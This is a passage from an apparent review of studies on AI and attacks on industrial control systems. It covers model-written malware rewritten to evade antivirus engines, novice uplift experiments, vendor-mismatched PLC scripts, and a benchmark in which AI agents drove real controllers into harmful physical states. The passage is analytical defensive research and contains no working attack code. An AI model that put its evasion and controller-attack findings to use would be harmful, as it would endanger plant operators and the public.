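If a tank's base is 1 m² and water flows in at 2 m³ an hour with nothing flowing out, the level rises by about 33 mm a minute. A generated record in which the true level rises half a metre in one second is wrong, and a detector that flags it has only detected a faulty simulation. An attacker can make a falsified reading jump by any amount, but the true level and the readings from sensors the attacker hasn't touched must still obey the physics. *L2M-AID* (2025) tries to achieve this by training a generator on SWaT's normal behaviour and then using it to insert attack sequences that the original dataset lacks. The generator learns how readings usually move together, but this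 doesn't guarantee that its output obeys the physics, especially in the abnormal conditions that attacks create.

Attacks also need to differ from one another. Suppose a model generates 100 attacks that are really five underlying patterns, with 20 near-copies of each. A detector that recognises four of the patterns will catch 80 attacks. If those were 100 separate cases, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate would run from about 71% to 87%. But the detector has really passed four tests out of five, and the interval for that runs from about 28% to over 99%. Statisticians adjust for such repetition with an effective sample size:

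n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1) · ρ)

Here n is the number of attacks, m is the number of copies per pattern, and ρ measures how similar the outcomes within a pattern are. With n = 100, m = 20 and ρ = 1 (the detector catches all copies of a pattern or none), n_eff is 5. If ρ is 0.5, n_eff is only about 9.5. Unequal numbers of copies make the score even less meaningful. If the pattern that the detector misses made up 4 of the 100 attacks instead of 20, the same detector would score 96%.

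Attack descriptions don't reliably show which attacks are copies of one another. The gas-pipeline dataset describes three of its attacks identically, as random values in place of the pressure reading. When Kus and colleagues left each one out of training in turn, the detectors still recognised two of them but did much worse on the third. The first two used implausible pressures, while the third mostly stayed within the normal range. Conversely, the mined rules from SWaT show that attacks with different descriptions can be the same test. It is probably safer to group attacks by what they do to the process and how far the readings depart from normal than to count descriptions.

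Labels, which mark the parts of a recording that belong to an attack, have to be right too. GridStratLLM labels network traffic well. Its attack programs send a fingerprint of every packet they alter, and the recording software matches it to a captured packet within a quarter of a second. Labelling the physical process is harder because an attack's effects can outlast it. In one of Umer and colleagues' tests, the water in the raw water tank kept rising after they ended the attack. If the label ends with the attack, a detector that then flags the rising water is scored as giving a false alarm. Some generated attacks may not qualify as attacks at all, such as the three mined rules that matched what the plant was already doing.

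Defenders most want to know whether training or tuning detectors on simulated attacks helps them catch real ones. A fair test would train or tune one detector with the generated attacks and another without them, and compare them at the same false-alarm rate on real incidents, or at least on attacks that another team carried out at another plant. Ahmed, Umer and colleagues, and Kellerer and Hagenmeyer all offer their attacks for improving detectors, but none of them ran such a test. The test would be hard to run at present. Kampourakis and colleagues found little evidence that detectors transfer even from one public dataset to another, and very few datasets come from real operations.

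### Whether attack plans help attackers

One objection to publishing a system that plans attacks on water and power equipment is that it helps attackers as much as defenders. The usual reply is that a plan for a testbed cannot simply be reused against an unknown plant. AttackLLM's patterns refer to SWaT's sensors and water levels, and GridStratLLM's planner depends on a signal list that the researchers wrote for one laboratory. An intruder elsewhere would have to get into the network and find out what each signal controls. Symantec's analysts lacked this kind of plant knowledge when they studied Stuxnet.

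This reply is convincing about the published patterns but less so about the ability to produce them. AttackLLM needs no recorded attacks, so an intruder who had stolen a plant's design documents and a few days of sensor data could give them to a model in the same way. The mining method would be useless without recordings of earlier attacks. If language models give attackers any uplift in planning, it is probably in turning stolen documents into a list of things to try. Nobody has measured how large that gain is. A process engineer with the same documents could also write a list, and Ahmed did not record how long his system took or how many of its ideas would have worked.

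Attack plans matter more once software can carry them out. GridStratLLM already combines planning and action, though it is given knowledge of the plant, and Zhou and colleagues tested agents that act directly on real controllers. Kellerer and Hagenmeyer suggest that future work should withhold some of this knowledge and have an agent explore the network. That experiment would show how much a model can work out about an unfamiliar plant on its own.

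## Tests of malware code written by language models

An attacker has to turn a plan into code to carry it out, and language models are especially good at writing code. But a model can produce convincing malware that doesn't compile, or that compiles but does nothing when run. Studies of model-written malware differ mostly in how far they test the code before counting it as a success.

### From agreement to a working attack

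If someone asks a model for a program that encrypts every document on a company's computers, five steps must succeed before the company loses its documents.

| Step | What a test checks | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | The model writes the code instead of refusing | The code may contain errors |
| Compilation | A compiler can turn the code into a program | The program may crash or do nothing |
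| Function | The program encrypts documents on a test machine | Security software may stop it |
| Survival | The program keeps running despite security software | The computer may hold nothing of value |
| Effect | The program does its damage in a defended network | Backups may limit the loss |

The chance of a successful attack is the product of the chances at each step, given success at the steps before:

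P(attack) = P(agrees) × P(compiles) × P(works) × P(survives) × P(succeeds in the network)

In an invented example, an attack has five steps with success rates of 90%, 80%, 50%, 30% and 20%, each measured only when the earlier steps have worked. The whole attack succeeds about 2% of the time. A study that stopped at the second step, compilation, would report a 72% success rate.

Low success rates at the early steps aren't very reassuring, because the attacker can retry in private. If the code doesn't compile, the attacker can immediately give the compiler's errors to the model and try again. In the invented example, about one attempt in three produces a program that works on the attacker's own machine, so five independent attempts would have an 89% chance of producing at least one. A failure inside the victim's network, however, may alert the defenders, and the attacker may not get a second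 attempt.

Much of the research doesn't test whether the generated malware works. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026) reviews 13 collections of malicious-code requests, which are mainly used to check whether models refuse. In *SkillShield* (2026), a study of defences for coding agents, a program scored the generated malware and nobody compiled it. That is a sensible and safe choice for a study of refusals, but it means we don't know whether any of the code worked.

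Other studies test whether the malware works or, in a limited way, whether it evades detection. *AI-Generated PowerShell Malware* (2026) ran model-written scripts in a sandbox, an isolated test machine, and compared the detection rules they triggered with those triggered by real malware. The paper acknowledges that a sandbox doesn't reproduce a live company network with working security products. *BypassGym* (2026) compares how earlier projects judged success. Dante-7B, a small model trained to write programs that launch other code, had to produce code that compiles. MalGEN, which uses several AI agents to write malware, was tested with a sandbox and VirusTotal, a website that scans files with dozens of antivirus engines. None of these projects tested an attack in a defended network.

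### Rewriting malware that already works

*LLMalMorph* (2025), by Akil, Li and colleagues, is one of the more detailed studies of malware variants. The team had a language model rewrite the source code of ten Windows malware programs, one function (a named block of code) at a time. The programs ranged from a 230-line virus to ransomware of about 8,000 lines. The model, Codestral-22B, was released in 2024 and is small enough to run on a single graphics card. It produced 618 variants from six kinds of rewriting instruction.

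The ten original programs already worked, so the experiment measures the model's ability to vary existing code and is not evidence that it could have created any of them. An attacker would also need the source code, and Jelodar, Bai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Large Language Model (LLM) for Software Security* that most malware circulates only in compiled form.

All 618 variants compiled because a team member with expertise in malware generation repaired any that failed, by correcting the syntax, changing project settings or restoring code that the model had left out. The compile rate is therefore 100% by design and does not measure what the model can do alone. The repairs were quick, taking 13.67 hours in total, or about 1.3 minutes per variant, but an expert made them. Akil and colleagues write that an attacker would need to know C or C++ and have a working understanding of Windows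 programming and cryptographic libraries, which rules out most novices.

To check whether a variant still did its job, the team recorded the Windows system functions that it called and compared them with the original's calls:

similarity = length of the longest common sequence of calls / number of calls by the original

A variant passed if it scored at least 0.96. If the original made 100 calls, the variant had to make at least 96 of them in the same order, with extra calls allowed in between. A variant could pass but no longer work, because the four missing calls might include the one that encrypts the documents. A working variant could also fail the test if it used a different cryptographic library.

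The team reported this score only for variants that fewer antivirus engines detected. The share that passed ranged from 20% for the encryption component of the Conti ransomware to 86% for RedPetya, another ransomware program. The "at least 66%" in the paper's introduction refers to the four programs with the highest shares. For five of the ten programs, fewer than half of the variants passed, and the average over all ten is 52%.

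On VirusTotal, 449 of the 618 variants (73%) had a lower detection rate than their original, counting even the smallest drop. Detection fell most for the simplest program, from 72% of engines for the original to an average of 41% for its variants. For four larger programs, the average fell by 10 to 15 percentage points, and for some others it barely changed. The abstract's claim that variants "effectively evade" antivirus engines means that fewer engines detect them. On average, 72% of engines still detected the variants of Dexter, a program that steals payment-card data. The 618 variants overlap heavily, because each one keeps the functions already rewritten and rewrites one more.

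The abstract also reports success rates of up to 91% against a machine-learning detector. The highest rate, 90.9%, is for one malware program and one kind of rewriting, and probably means that ten of eleven variants evaded detection. The detector recognised only four of the original programs, which gives 24 combinations of program and rewriting instruction. In 15 of these, no variant evaded detection.

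Akil and colleagues came close to measuring uplift by running Malguise, an existing tool that alters compiled malware without a language model, on the same four programs. The language model's variants had lower average detection rates on VirusTotal for three of the programs, by between 2 and 6 percentage points, and a slightly higher rate for the fourth. The comparison is rough because Malguise made only one variant per program and had optimised it against a different detector. The team calls the improvements marginal. A newer model might do better, especially on the repairs, but this experiment supports a gain of a few percentage points in evading detection for someone who already has malware and knows how to fix it.

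### From a feature vector to a program

The synthetic feature vectors in detector research are useless to attackers unless someone can turn them into programs. Dondapati, Gurram and Botacin tried to do this in *When GANs meet LLMs*. Each of their vectors has up to 1,500 entries, which record whether a program file refers to particular functions and libraries. A GAN changes the entries until a detector classifies the vector as harmless. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that ran on GPT-4o at the time, then rewrites the program to match the changed vector.

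The model starts from source code that it has already written in ten parts, in response to requests that the researchers prepared. Each part does a small job, such as deleting a file or decoding text. The model uses the vector only to determine which functions to add or conceal. This is much easier than reconstructing a program from a vector alone, such as the averaged opcode vectors in Bao and colleagues' study.

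Getting ten parts to work together was still hard. The researchers requested five versions of each part, which allows 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, combinations. One faulty part spoils every combination that contains it. Between 120,000 and 140,000 combinations compiled (the paper gives both figures), and 5,600 of those, or about 4%, worked in a sandbox. Compiling is therefore weak evidence that a program works. With only one or two versions of each part, no complete program compiled. The 5,600 working programs are more than enough for an attacker, who needs only one, but they are poor evidence of variety because they all come from at most 50 pieces of code.

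The experiments also show that evasion rates measured on altered vectors overstate how often working malware would escape detection. With vectors of 150 entries, all three GANs fooled their detectors more than 97% of the time. However, about 80% of the altered vectors for ordinary programs, and 99% of those for software libraries, had lost functions that the malware might need. When the researchers forbade such removals, the success rate fell to about 70% for ordinary programs and 20–30% for libraries.

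Copilot was supposed to make up the difference by writing code that did the same job without the telltale functions. After three rounds of changes, evasion rose by between 22% and 54%, depending on the GAN, which was well short of the 97% for vectors. One obstacle was that Copilot could not always write code that compiled for the extra functions the GANs specified. It failed at least once in at least 60% of the programs, and in 99% for one GAN. A stronger coding model would presumably fail less often, so this part of the result will soon be out of date.

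The changes affected commercial antivirus engines much less than the research detectors. Before the changes, an average of 48 to 56 VirusTotal engines detected each program, depending on the GAN. After two rounds, the average was 46 to 55. Some programs escaped more than 20 additional engines in a round, and Dondapati and colleagues argue that attackers would choose those. That is reasonable, though detection also seems to have increased during the two-week experiment as antivirus companies updated their products.

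Against each of two research detectors, the best existing technique without a language model succeeded every time. Even after ten rounds, the new system succeeded 54% of the time against one and 99% against the other. An attacker who only wanted to evade those detectors would have gained nothing from the language model.

Defenders may gain more, since retraining a detector on the generated programs raised its score on later malware from 78.5% to 89.5%. The programs ran, so this result is more convincing than a similar one based only on vectors. But the researchers did not check whether the same number of malware programs from another source would have helped as much.

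### Why evading a file scanner proves little

He, Yan and colleagues, in *From Large Language Models to Adversarial Malware* (2025), report that malware altered with the help of a language model evaded 12 commercial antivirus engines 89.92% of the time on average. This figure applies only to static detection, because the researchers left out products that detect malware by its behaviour. All 500 test files had also already evaded a research classifier. The researchers did not test their conclusion that people with minimal technical expertise can produce such malware, since no such people took part.

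Evading static detection has some value to an attacker, because a scanner may block a file before it runs. But ransomware still has to encrypt documents, however new the file looks, and behavioural detection monitors for actions like that.

A variant passes the function test in *LLMalMorph* only if it makes nearly all of the original's system calls in the original order, and system calls are much of what a behavioural detector observes. A variant that passes may therefore look new to a file scanner and almost unchanged to a behavioural detector. The behavioural detector may still miss the variant, as it may have missed the original, or react only after the program has encrypted some of the documents. A static evasion rate doesn't help predict whether or when a behavioural detector will catch the variant.

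### Novices with model-written code

*Script Kiddie Uplift*, a paper by Che, Poveda and colleagues for the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, studies script kiddies, the low-skilled, opportunistic attackers whom these technical tests leave out. The team designed eight tasks that such an attacker might attempt, covering five tactics in MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue (a tactic is an attacker's immediate aim, such as getting into a system or stealing data). They tested ten models from mid-2025.

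Their measure, "procedural misuse amplification", is whether a model helps with a harmful goal when asked only for the harmless-looking steps toward it. The models rarely refused, and most produced functionally complete code. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini produced the code closest to being ready for use. This part of the study has no baseline, so on its own it can't measure uplift. It also starts from steps that experts had already checked for feasibility. A novice would have to work out those steps first, and knowing what to ask for may be a large part of the skill.

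The other part of the study has a human baseline. Thirty-eight novices made 101 attempts at the eight tasks, some with model-written code and some with only the internet. Those with the code got 0.88 steps further on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 1.71. They also completed more steps in seven of the eight tasks. If the code made no difference and each task were a coin toss, one group or the other would do better on at least seven of the eight about 7% of the time.

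A second analysis, which combined the effects task by task, was less clear. It estimated a 59% chance that a randomly chosen participant with the code would do better than one without it, where 50% means no difference. The interval ran from 46% to 72%, so the result is not statistically significant. Che and colleagues attribute this to the small number of tasks, which seems plausible because both analyses favor the participants with the code. Together, the analyses are moderate evidence that the code helped novices make progress, though a novice can get further through an attack and still fail to complete it.

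The study also reports that weaker participants gained most, closing 47% of their gap to the top performers on average. Some of this may be regression to the mean. If the team identified weak participants by their scores without the code, some of them had scored below their usual level and would probably have improved on a second attempt anyway.

### Tests on models from 2026

Most of the models in these experiments were out of date by 2026, and the few tests on newer models cover fewer of the steps needed for an attack. In *ORCAGen* (2026), researchers had models write small demonstration malware for testing software that deceives or neutralises real malware. The code from GPT-5.5 ran at the first attempt in 93.33% of cases. Gemini 3.5 Flash succeeded every time with keyloggers, which record what someone types, but only 60% of the time with ransomware and with programs that steal information.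 Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, refused to write the malware.

These percentages fit a test with five programs of each of three types, in which 93.33% is 14 out of 15 and 60% is three out of five. With so few programs, the true rate behind the 60% could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. GPT-4o, released two years before the test, scored the same 93.33% as GPT-5.5, which is much better at programming, so the programs were probably too simple to separate a strong model from a weak one. The results show that current models can write basic malware that runs, but they provide very little evidence about the most these models could do.

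*From Billion-Scale to Million-Scale Language Models* (2026) tested small models, with fewer than two billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Malware could carry such a model and run it on an infected computer, without contacting an AI company that might refuse or notice. The researchers gave the models two tasks that an intruder might need after breaking in, and judged them not yet good enough to write sophisticated malware on their own. But performance improved sharply between one and two billion parameters, a smaller size than the researchers had expected.

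*BypassGym* sets the most demanding test of the group. An AI agent has to write a program that launches a given piece of code on a computer with endpoint detection and response (EDR), security software that monitors running programs and can stop them. The agent succeeds only if the code runs and the EDR does not stop it. This avoids the main weakness of the scanner studies, but the test covers only one protected computer. On a defended network, an intruder also has to get in, find the important machines and avoid the staff who investigate alarms.

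## Tests of model-written scripts for industrial controllers

Researchers can test Windows ransomware on most Windows computers, but industrial controllers are much less uniform. A client script has to use a protocol that its target supports, so a script that works on a Siemens PLC will usually get no useful reply from a Schneider Electric PLC. A language model can therefore write Python that runs without errors on a laptop but doesn't work on the controller it was written for.

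### Five models, three vendors

Cook, Stoica, Shah and Pezaros (2026) studied model-written scripts for industrial controllers in *With Power comes Responsibility*, published in ACM Transactions on Privacy and Security. This account of their experiment relies on two later papers, by Rashid and colleagues and by Zhou and colleagues, which describe its design but not how often the scripts worked.

Cook and colleagues asked five general-purpose models for Python scripts that carry out techniques from ATT&CK for ICS, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on industrial control systems. The targets were controllers from three vendors, and each prompt gave one of three levels of information about the target. The team then tested scripts on live controllers.

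The three levels of information matter most for uplift, because an attacker who has to tell the model everything about a controller has already done much of the work of preparing an attack. Suppose (these figures are invented) that 60% of scripts worked when the prompt described the controller in detail, and 50% worked when it gave almost no detail. The model would then be supplying most of what the attacker lacked. If the second figure were 5%, the attacker would still need to investigate the target first.

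Even real figures of this kind would not measure uplift, because the experiment, as Rashid and colleagues describe it, did not compare people who used a model with people who did not. The industrial libraries these scripts use are public and documented, so a competent programmer can write a client script without AI.

Running scripts on live controllers gives much better evidence than checking that they compile. But in a table comparing earlier studies, Zhou and colleagues list this study as using real PLCs with no physical process responding to them, and as only partly validating physical effects. A script therefore probably counted as a success if the controller gave the expected response, even if its control logic would then have undone the change.

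### A real library for the wrong controller

Rashid and colleagues examined 883 scripts from Cook and colleagues' experiment, without running them, to look for libraries that did not match the controller's vendor. Many industrial Python libraries work with only one vendor's equipment. For instance, snap7 implements a Siemens protocol, and pycomm3 implements one used by Rockwell. A model asked to write a script for a Schneider controller will often import one of these two. Such a script is valid Python, and the library and its functions exist, but the library's documentation does not list Schneider controllers.

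Existing checks on generated code tend to miss this kind of mismatch. Language models sometimes import libraries that don't exist, so researchers have built tools that look up each library and function to confirm that it exists. In a subset of 168 scripts, Rashid and colleagues found 29 with a mismatch, and a check of this type flagged only one of them.

Their own rule needs two pieces of information, the vendor v of the target and the set L(s) of industrial libraries that the script s imports. A library is valid for v if at least one of the protocols it implements is either vendor-neutral or documented for v. The rule collects the libraries that fail this condition:

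M(s, v) = {ℓ in L(s) : ℓ is not valid for v}

The rule flags a script as mismatched if M is not empty. A script for a Schneider controller that imports only snap7 gives M = {snap7}, so the rule flags it. If the script imports only a Modbus TCP library, M is empty, because the rule treats that protocol as vendor-neutral. If it imports both libraries, M = {snap7} and the rule flags the script, even though the Modbus part may work.

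Each flag includes the library's name, so an engineer can check it by hand. Rashid and colleagues say a flag shows only that the documentation doesn't list the library for the stated target. The script might still reach the controller through a gateway that translates between protocols, or the library might have an undocumented mode.

They counted the errors in three ways.

| What counts as an error | Errors | Scripts | Rate | 95% interval |
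|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any mismatched library | 180 | 883 | 20.4% | 17.9–23.2% |
| A mismatched library, single-vendor targets only | 136 | 833 | 16.3% | 14.0–19.0% |
| As above, and the library reaches a communication call | 118 | 833 | 14.2% | 12.0–16.7% |

The second count leaves out 50 scripts that name more than one vendor. Leaving them out seems right, since the rule had flagged 44 of them, probably because a script for several vendors' controllers has good reason to import several libraries.

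The third count also requires the script to use the library for a communication function, such as connecting to a controller or reading a value from it. Most of the original 180 mismatched scripts do, but three import the library and never use it, and another 19 use it without reaching a communication function. Rashid and colleagues treat 14.2%, about one script in seven, as their main estimate.

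All 180 errors involve the same two libraries. Scripts used the Siemens library for Schneider controllers 73 times and for Rockwell controllers 43 times, which together make up nearly two-thirds of the errors. They used the Rockwell library for Siemens controllers 45 times and for Schneider controllers 19 times. Perhaps the models fall back on whichever library appeared most often in their training data, though the audit did not test this.

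### How firm the figure is

The error rate of one in seven is less certain than its narrow interval suggests. Rashid and colleagues took each script's target from its file name, which may not match what the prompt asked for. To see how much this mattered, they found 318 scripts whose code also names a vendor and identified the target both ways. Both methods gave the same vendor for 84.9% of these scripts, but the error rate was 23.9% when the target came from the file name and 11.6% when it came from the code. Thirty-five scripts had an error under both methods, 41 only when the file name was used and two only when the code was used.

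The imbalance arises because a script that imports the Siemens library usually mentions Siemens somewhere in its text, so a target taken from the text will nearly always agree with the library. Whether the file name or the text gives the right target depends on the prompt. If the prompt asked for a Schneider script and the model wrote an entirely Siemens one, the file name is right, and the model made a bigger mistake than choosing the wrong library. If the file name is misleading, the model may have made no mistake. Rashid and colleagues have published a worksheet for two people to judge every flagged script independently, but they leave the judging to future work.

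The true number of mismatches could also be higher than estimated, because the rule covers only seven of 24 mainstream Python packages for industrial equipment, and a script that relies on any of the other 17 passes automatically. The intervals in the table treat the 883 scripts as independent, although five models wrote all of them and a model that confuses two vendors once will probably do so again. The effective sample is therefore smaller than 883, as it is with near-copies of simulated attacks.

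The error rate also varied with the amount of information in the prompt. Scripts for tasks labelled "easy" had a mismatch 37.9% of the time, compared with about 14% for the other two levels. Rashid and colleagues could not establish whether "easy" meant that the prompt gave more information about the target or less, so they draw no conclusion. The higher rate would make sense if it meant less, because a model with little information has to guess. If it meant more, the result would be odd, and the extra detail may have confused the models.

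The 14.2% figure does not mean that the other 86% of the scripts work. A script with the right vendor's library can still be written for the wrong family of device or read from the wrong place in the controller's memory. The audit doesn't check for those errors, and identifying some of them requires knowledge of the individual plant.

A mismatch also doesn't necessarily stop an attacker. If the controller doesn't respond, someone who knows the equipment will realise that the library is wrong and ask for another, though a novice may not know why nothing happened. Agents that use a controller's live responses to correct errors may not need a knowledgeable person. Rashid and colleagues also acknowledge that attackers could use a mismatch checker to fix their own scripts, and they withdrew an earlier statement that their work gives attackers nothing. The audit's findings therefore apply mainly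 to a novice who asks for a script once and runs it unchanged.

### Zero errors in 28 human files

This error is a particular weakness of language models only if people make it less often. Rashid and colleagues collected 190 files from public repositories of industrial software, but they could identify a target vendor in only 28, and none of those had a mismatch.

To find out how common the error could still be among people, the team used the Wilson interval. For an observed proportion p̂ among n files, its limits are

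[p̂ + z²/2n ± z · √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. When p̂ is 0, the lower limit is 0 and the upper limit simplifies to

z² / (n + z²) = 3.84 / (28 + 3.84) ≈ 12.1%

People could therefore be making this error in nearly one file in eight, and the sample cannot show that they avoid it.

The human sample is small, but the main difficulty is that it isn't random. If people made the error in 14.2% of files, as the models apparently do, a random sample of 28 files would contain no errors only about 1.4% of the time, which would suggest that people do better. However, 142 of the 190 human files are the source code or tests of software libraries. The tests for a Siemens library import that library and would hardly import a rival's, so there is almost no chance of the error appearing in them. A fair comparison needs standalone scripts that people wrote for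 the same sort of task, and Rashid and colleagues name the lack of such a collection as the main obstacle.

### Why a near-perfect detector of AI code failed

Rashid and colleagues also used the two collections to train classifiers that tell machine-written code from human code, using 168 files of each kind. The best classifier counted sequences of three to five characters and achieved a perfect macro-F1 (the F1 score averaged over the two classes) of 1.000.

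They then ran the usual checks for whether the classifier had memorised its training data. They held back all the scripts for certain attack techniques, then all those from one model, then all those for one vendor, and tested the classifier on the scripts they had held back. It scored 1.000 every time, and 0.994 on human repositories outside the training data. They say that a study with results like these would pass peer review.

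The classifier was nevertheless worthless as a detector of authorship. Of the human files, 95.2% end with a newline, the invisible character that marks the end of a line. None of the machine-written files do, because of the way the generated scripts had been saved. Someone who ignored the code and called every file with a final newline human would be right about 97.6% of the time on equal numbers of each kind:

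(100% + 95.2%) / 2 = 97.6%

The score was still 1.000 after Rashid and colleagues removed the comments, rebuilt every file in a standard layout and replaced the names that programmers had chosen, so adding the missing newlines would not have fixed the experiment. The two collections contain different kinds of program, and the classifier was separating standalone scripts from libraries and their tests. The word "pytest", the name of a testing tool, appears in 49.4% of the human files and in none of the generated ones, while "print" appears in 97.6% of the generated files and 24.4% of the human ones. Holding back one model's scripts could not reveal this problem, because every model had written standalone scripts.

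The team had earlier reported, using the same material, that adding knowledge of industrial vendors and protocols improved the detection of machine-written code by 4.2 points. They now retract that claim because one component, meant to spot invented libraries, had been reacting to human-written files that import other files from their own repository.

A classifier trained this way could not confirm reports that attackers have used AI-generated scripts, such as the US government statement cited in Infosecurity Magazine's *ICS Operators Warned of AI-Driven Attacks on Siemens PLCs*.

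### Control logic for legitimate use

Engineers who use language models to write control logic can catch more of the models' mistakes with tools that test a program before it reaches a plant. *LLM4PLC* (Fakih, Dharmaji and colleagues, 2024), an early example, connected several of these tools to a model. A user describes the program, and the model writes it in structured text. A grammar checker, a compiler and a formal verifier then examine the program, and the model uses their error reports in its next attempt.

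A compiler detects code that breaks the rules of the programming language, while a formal verifier checks whether a program can ever violate a stated property. For the water tank, the property might be that the pump is always off at the end of a scan if the level is above 80%. Suppose a model writes a program that applies this rule first and then switches the pump on whenever an operator presses a manual button. The program compiles and would pass most casual tests, but the verifier reports a case that breaks the property, such as a level of 85% with the button pressed. The model can use that case to correct the program. The verifier checks only the properties it is given, so it will not detect a program that lets the pump run dry unless someone has specified that this must never happen.

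LLM4PLC raised the rate of successful generation from 47% to 72%, and experts' ratings of the code rose from 2.25 to 7.75 out of 10. Additional training and better prompts contributed to the improvement along with the tools, so the results don't isolate the effect of the tools' feedback. The team validated the system on a small manufacturing testbed. Its models, which included GPT-4 and Code Llama, are now outdated, so the percentages are a poor guide to what current models can do.

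Later studies use newer models or test more systematically. *Generation of PLC Code using Large Language Models* compares Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek V3 and Grok V3 on structured text and on function block diagrams, which represent a program as connected boxes. It reports separately how many programs load into CODESYS (a widely used controller programming environment), how many compile, and how many meet the specification.

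*Benchmarking and validation of prompting techniques for AI-assisted industrial PLC programming* tests 21 ways of prompting on 25 industrial tasks, using engineering software from Siemens and Beckhoff. One of its several checks is BLEU, which scores how closely a text's wording matches a reference. BLEU is a poor guide to whether control logic is safe, because changing "above 80%" to "below 80%" in the tank program leaves nearly all the wording intact but reverses the rule that stops the pump. Judging safety therefore depends mostly on the other checks.

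Agents4PLC, which Zhou and colleagues include in their survey, uses AI agents both to write controller code and to verify it. Its journal version appeared in May 2026.

### Whether better control logic means better attacks

This progress probably matters little for client scripts. Attackers usually write them in Python, which models already write well. A compiler for control logic does not check Python, and it would not have caught the mismatches that Rashid and colleagues found, since those scripts are valid Python that calls real functions. Information about the target would help. A table of vendors and libraries provides a little of it, and a response from the controller provides more.

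Models' progress in writing control logic matters more for attacks that replace the program inside a controller, as Stuxnet did. A compiler accepts harmful logic as well as safe logic, and a verifier checks a program against the properties its user chooses. If models get better at writing logic that meets an engineer's specification, they presumably also get better at meeting an attacker's.

The specification is the hard part for an attacker, however. The engineers in these studies start with a description of what the program should do, and in a real project they also know what is connected to each output. They can load the program with the owner's permission and watch it run. An intruder would have to discover how the plant works, gain the access needed to replace a program, and keep operators from noticing the change. Researchers studying legitimate control logic have no reason to test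 any of these steps.

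## Experiments with AI agents on real controllers

An intruder who doesn't know how a plant is set up can try to learn by changing values on the controller and watching how the process responds. In August 2026, Zhou and colleagues published PLCBench, a benchmark that tests whether AI agents can do this alone. The agents saw how a real controller responded to each step and could correct their mistakes, unlike a model that writes one script and stops. They reached a harmful physical goal in 75 of 240 attempts, and one of the five models accounted for about half of the successes.

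### 240 attempts on four controllers

The benchmark uses one PLC each from Siemens, Schneider Electric, Beckhoff and Mitsubishi Electric. The PLCs are real, but a computer simulates the machinery, sending each PLC sensor readings and responding to its commands. Each PLC controls four simulated processes in turn: a single water tank, a heater, a tank in which level and temperature affect each other, and four linked tanks fed by two pumps.

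Five models (GPT 5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Kimi K2.7 and Sonnet 5) each attempted all 16 pairings of controller and process three times, for a total of 240 runs. Each run was limited to 100 actions or one hour. An action could be a whole Python script, so a model could do a lot of work in 100 actions.

Each agent received the controller's network address, a description of the process, a harmful goal and limited process readings. It could use a command line, Python and public protocol libraries. It did not receive the control program or a method of attack, and it had to work out which protocol the controller used and which stored value belonged to which pump or sensor. The rules also barred agents from holding the process in place by continuously rewriting a value.

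The standard instructions gave the agents some help by stating that the goal was achievable, discouraging them from giving up, and describing a general method of changing one thing at a time and checking the result. A real intruder wouldn't know whether the goal was achievable. The instructions also stated that the testbed's owner had authorised the work, so the results are weak evidence of how often these models would agree to help an actual attacker.

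Every pairing had to pass two checks before the agents tried it. The process had to stay out of the harmful state for an hour without interference, and a script given full details of the set-up had to be able to reach the goal. The script took between 50 seconds and just under six minutes. These checks make it unlikely that an agent failed because of broken equipment or an impossible goal.

### Six stages and a 30-second rule

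Zhou and colleagues recorded the network traffic and the simulated process outside the agents' view. They then applied fixed rules to these records to decide how far each run had got, and did not count an agent's own claim of success.

| Stage | What had to happen | Runs that got there | Lost since the previous stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service found | The agent identified the service through which the controller communicates | 191 | 49 |
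| Data read | The controller returned data | 142 | 49 |
| Value written | The controller accepted a change to any value | 141 | 1 |
| Relevant value written | The change was to a value used in running the process | 137 | 4 |
| Process disturbed | The process stayed in a warning range for 5 seconds | 115 | 22 |
| Goal sustained | The full harmful state lasted 30 seconds | 75 | 40 |

The simulation recorded the process ten times a second, so the harmful state had to hold for about 300 consecutive readings. A single reading outside that state restarted the count.

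This rule exists because control logic undoes many changes, such as an intruder switching on the pump of a tank that is already too full. A benchmark that counted accepted commands, or brief rises in the water level, would score that as a successful attack. The control logic has time to respond within 30 seconds, so the agent has to find a change that the logic doesn't reverse. In three of the four processes, the controller also returned to automatic operation about three seconds after anyone switched it to manual.

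Thirty seconds is still a figure the researchers chose, not the point at which equipment breaks. Some real machinery would be damaged sooner, and some would tolerate the same condition for hours.

### Where the runs failed

The losses fall into two large groups with very little between them. Ninety-eight runs stopped before the agent had read any data, 62 stopped after it had changed a relevant value, and only five stopped in between. Multiplying the success rates of the six stages gives the overall rate:

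191/240 × 142/191 × 141/142 × 137/141 × 115/137 × 75/115 = 75/240 ≈ 31.3%

In the middle stages, 96% of the runs that read data went on to change a relevant value. This rate reflects the laboratory's settings as much as the models' skill; Zhou and colleagues describe the controllers' configurations as deliberately writable. A plant that allowed only approved computers to write to its controllers might stop many more attacks at this point.

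A test that only requires plans would not reveal the early failures. The security company Frenos ran such a test, and three leading commercial models produced workable plans in 89.5% to 92.9% of attempts, according to Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts*. But Frenos also found that models sometimes left out critical steps or assumed access they did not have, an assumption that leads to an error message or no reply when an agent acts on a real controller.

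Among runs in which the agent made a relevant write, success varied widely by process. Agents sustained the goal in 25 of 34 runs on the single tank, 20 of 36 on the heater, 19 of 34 on the tank with linked level and temperature, and 11 of 33 on the four tanks. The four-tank goal was to keep one tank too full while another stayed at a normal-looking level, although a change to either pump affects several tanks. In 14 of those 33 runs, the agent never disturbed the process. On the heater and the linked tank, agents disturbed the process in 65 of 70 runs but sustained the goal in only 39. The final goal was stricter than the warning condition and also had to be held for longer, so these failures don't all come from the 30-second rule.

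The controllers' protections also left some harmful states uncovered, and the agents' goals were among them. In the single tank, for example, the harmful range began a little below the level that started emergency drainage, so an agent could succeed without triggering it. Zhou and colleagues conclude that plants should guard whole hazardous regions instead of only the extremes, and should have safety mechanisms that an intruder cannot change through the same interface. That seems right, but the study included only pairings in which a script could reach the goal. The 31.3% therefore applies to systems known to have such a gap in protection, and is not an estimate of how many real plants have one.

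### GPT 5.5 and the other four models

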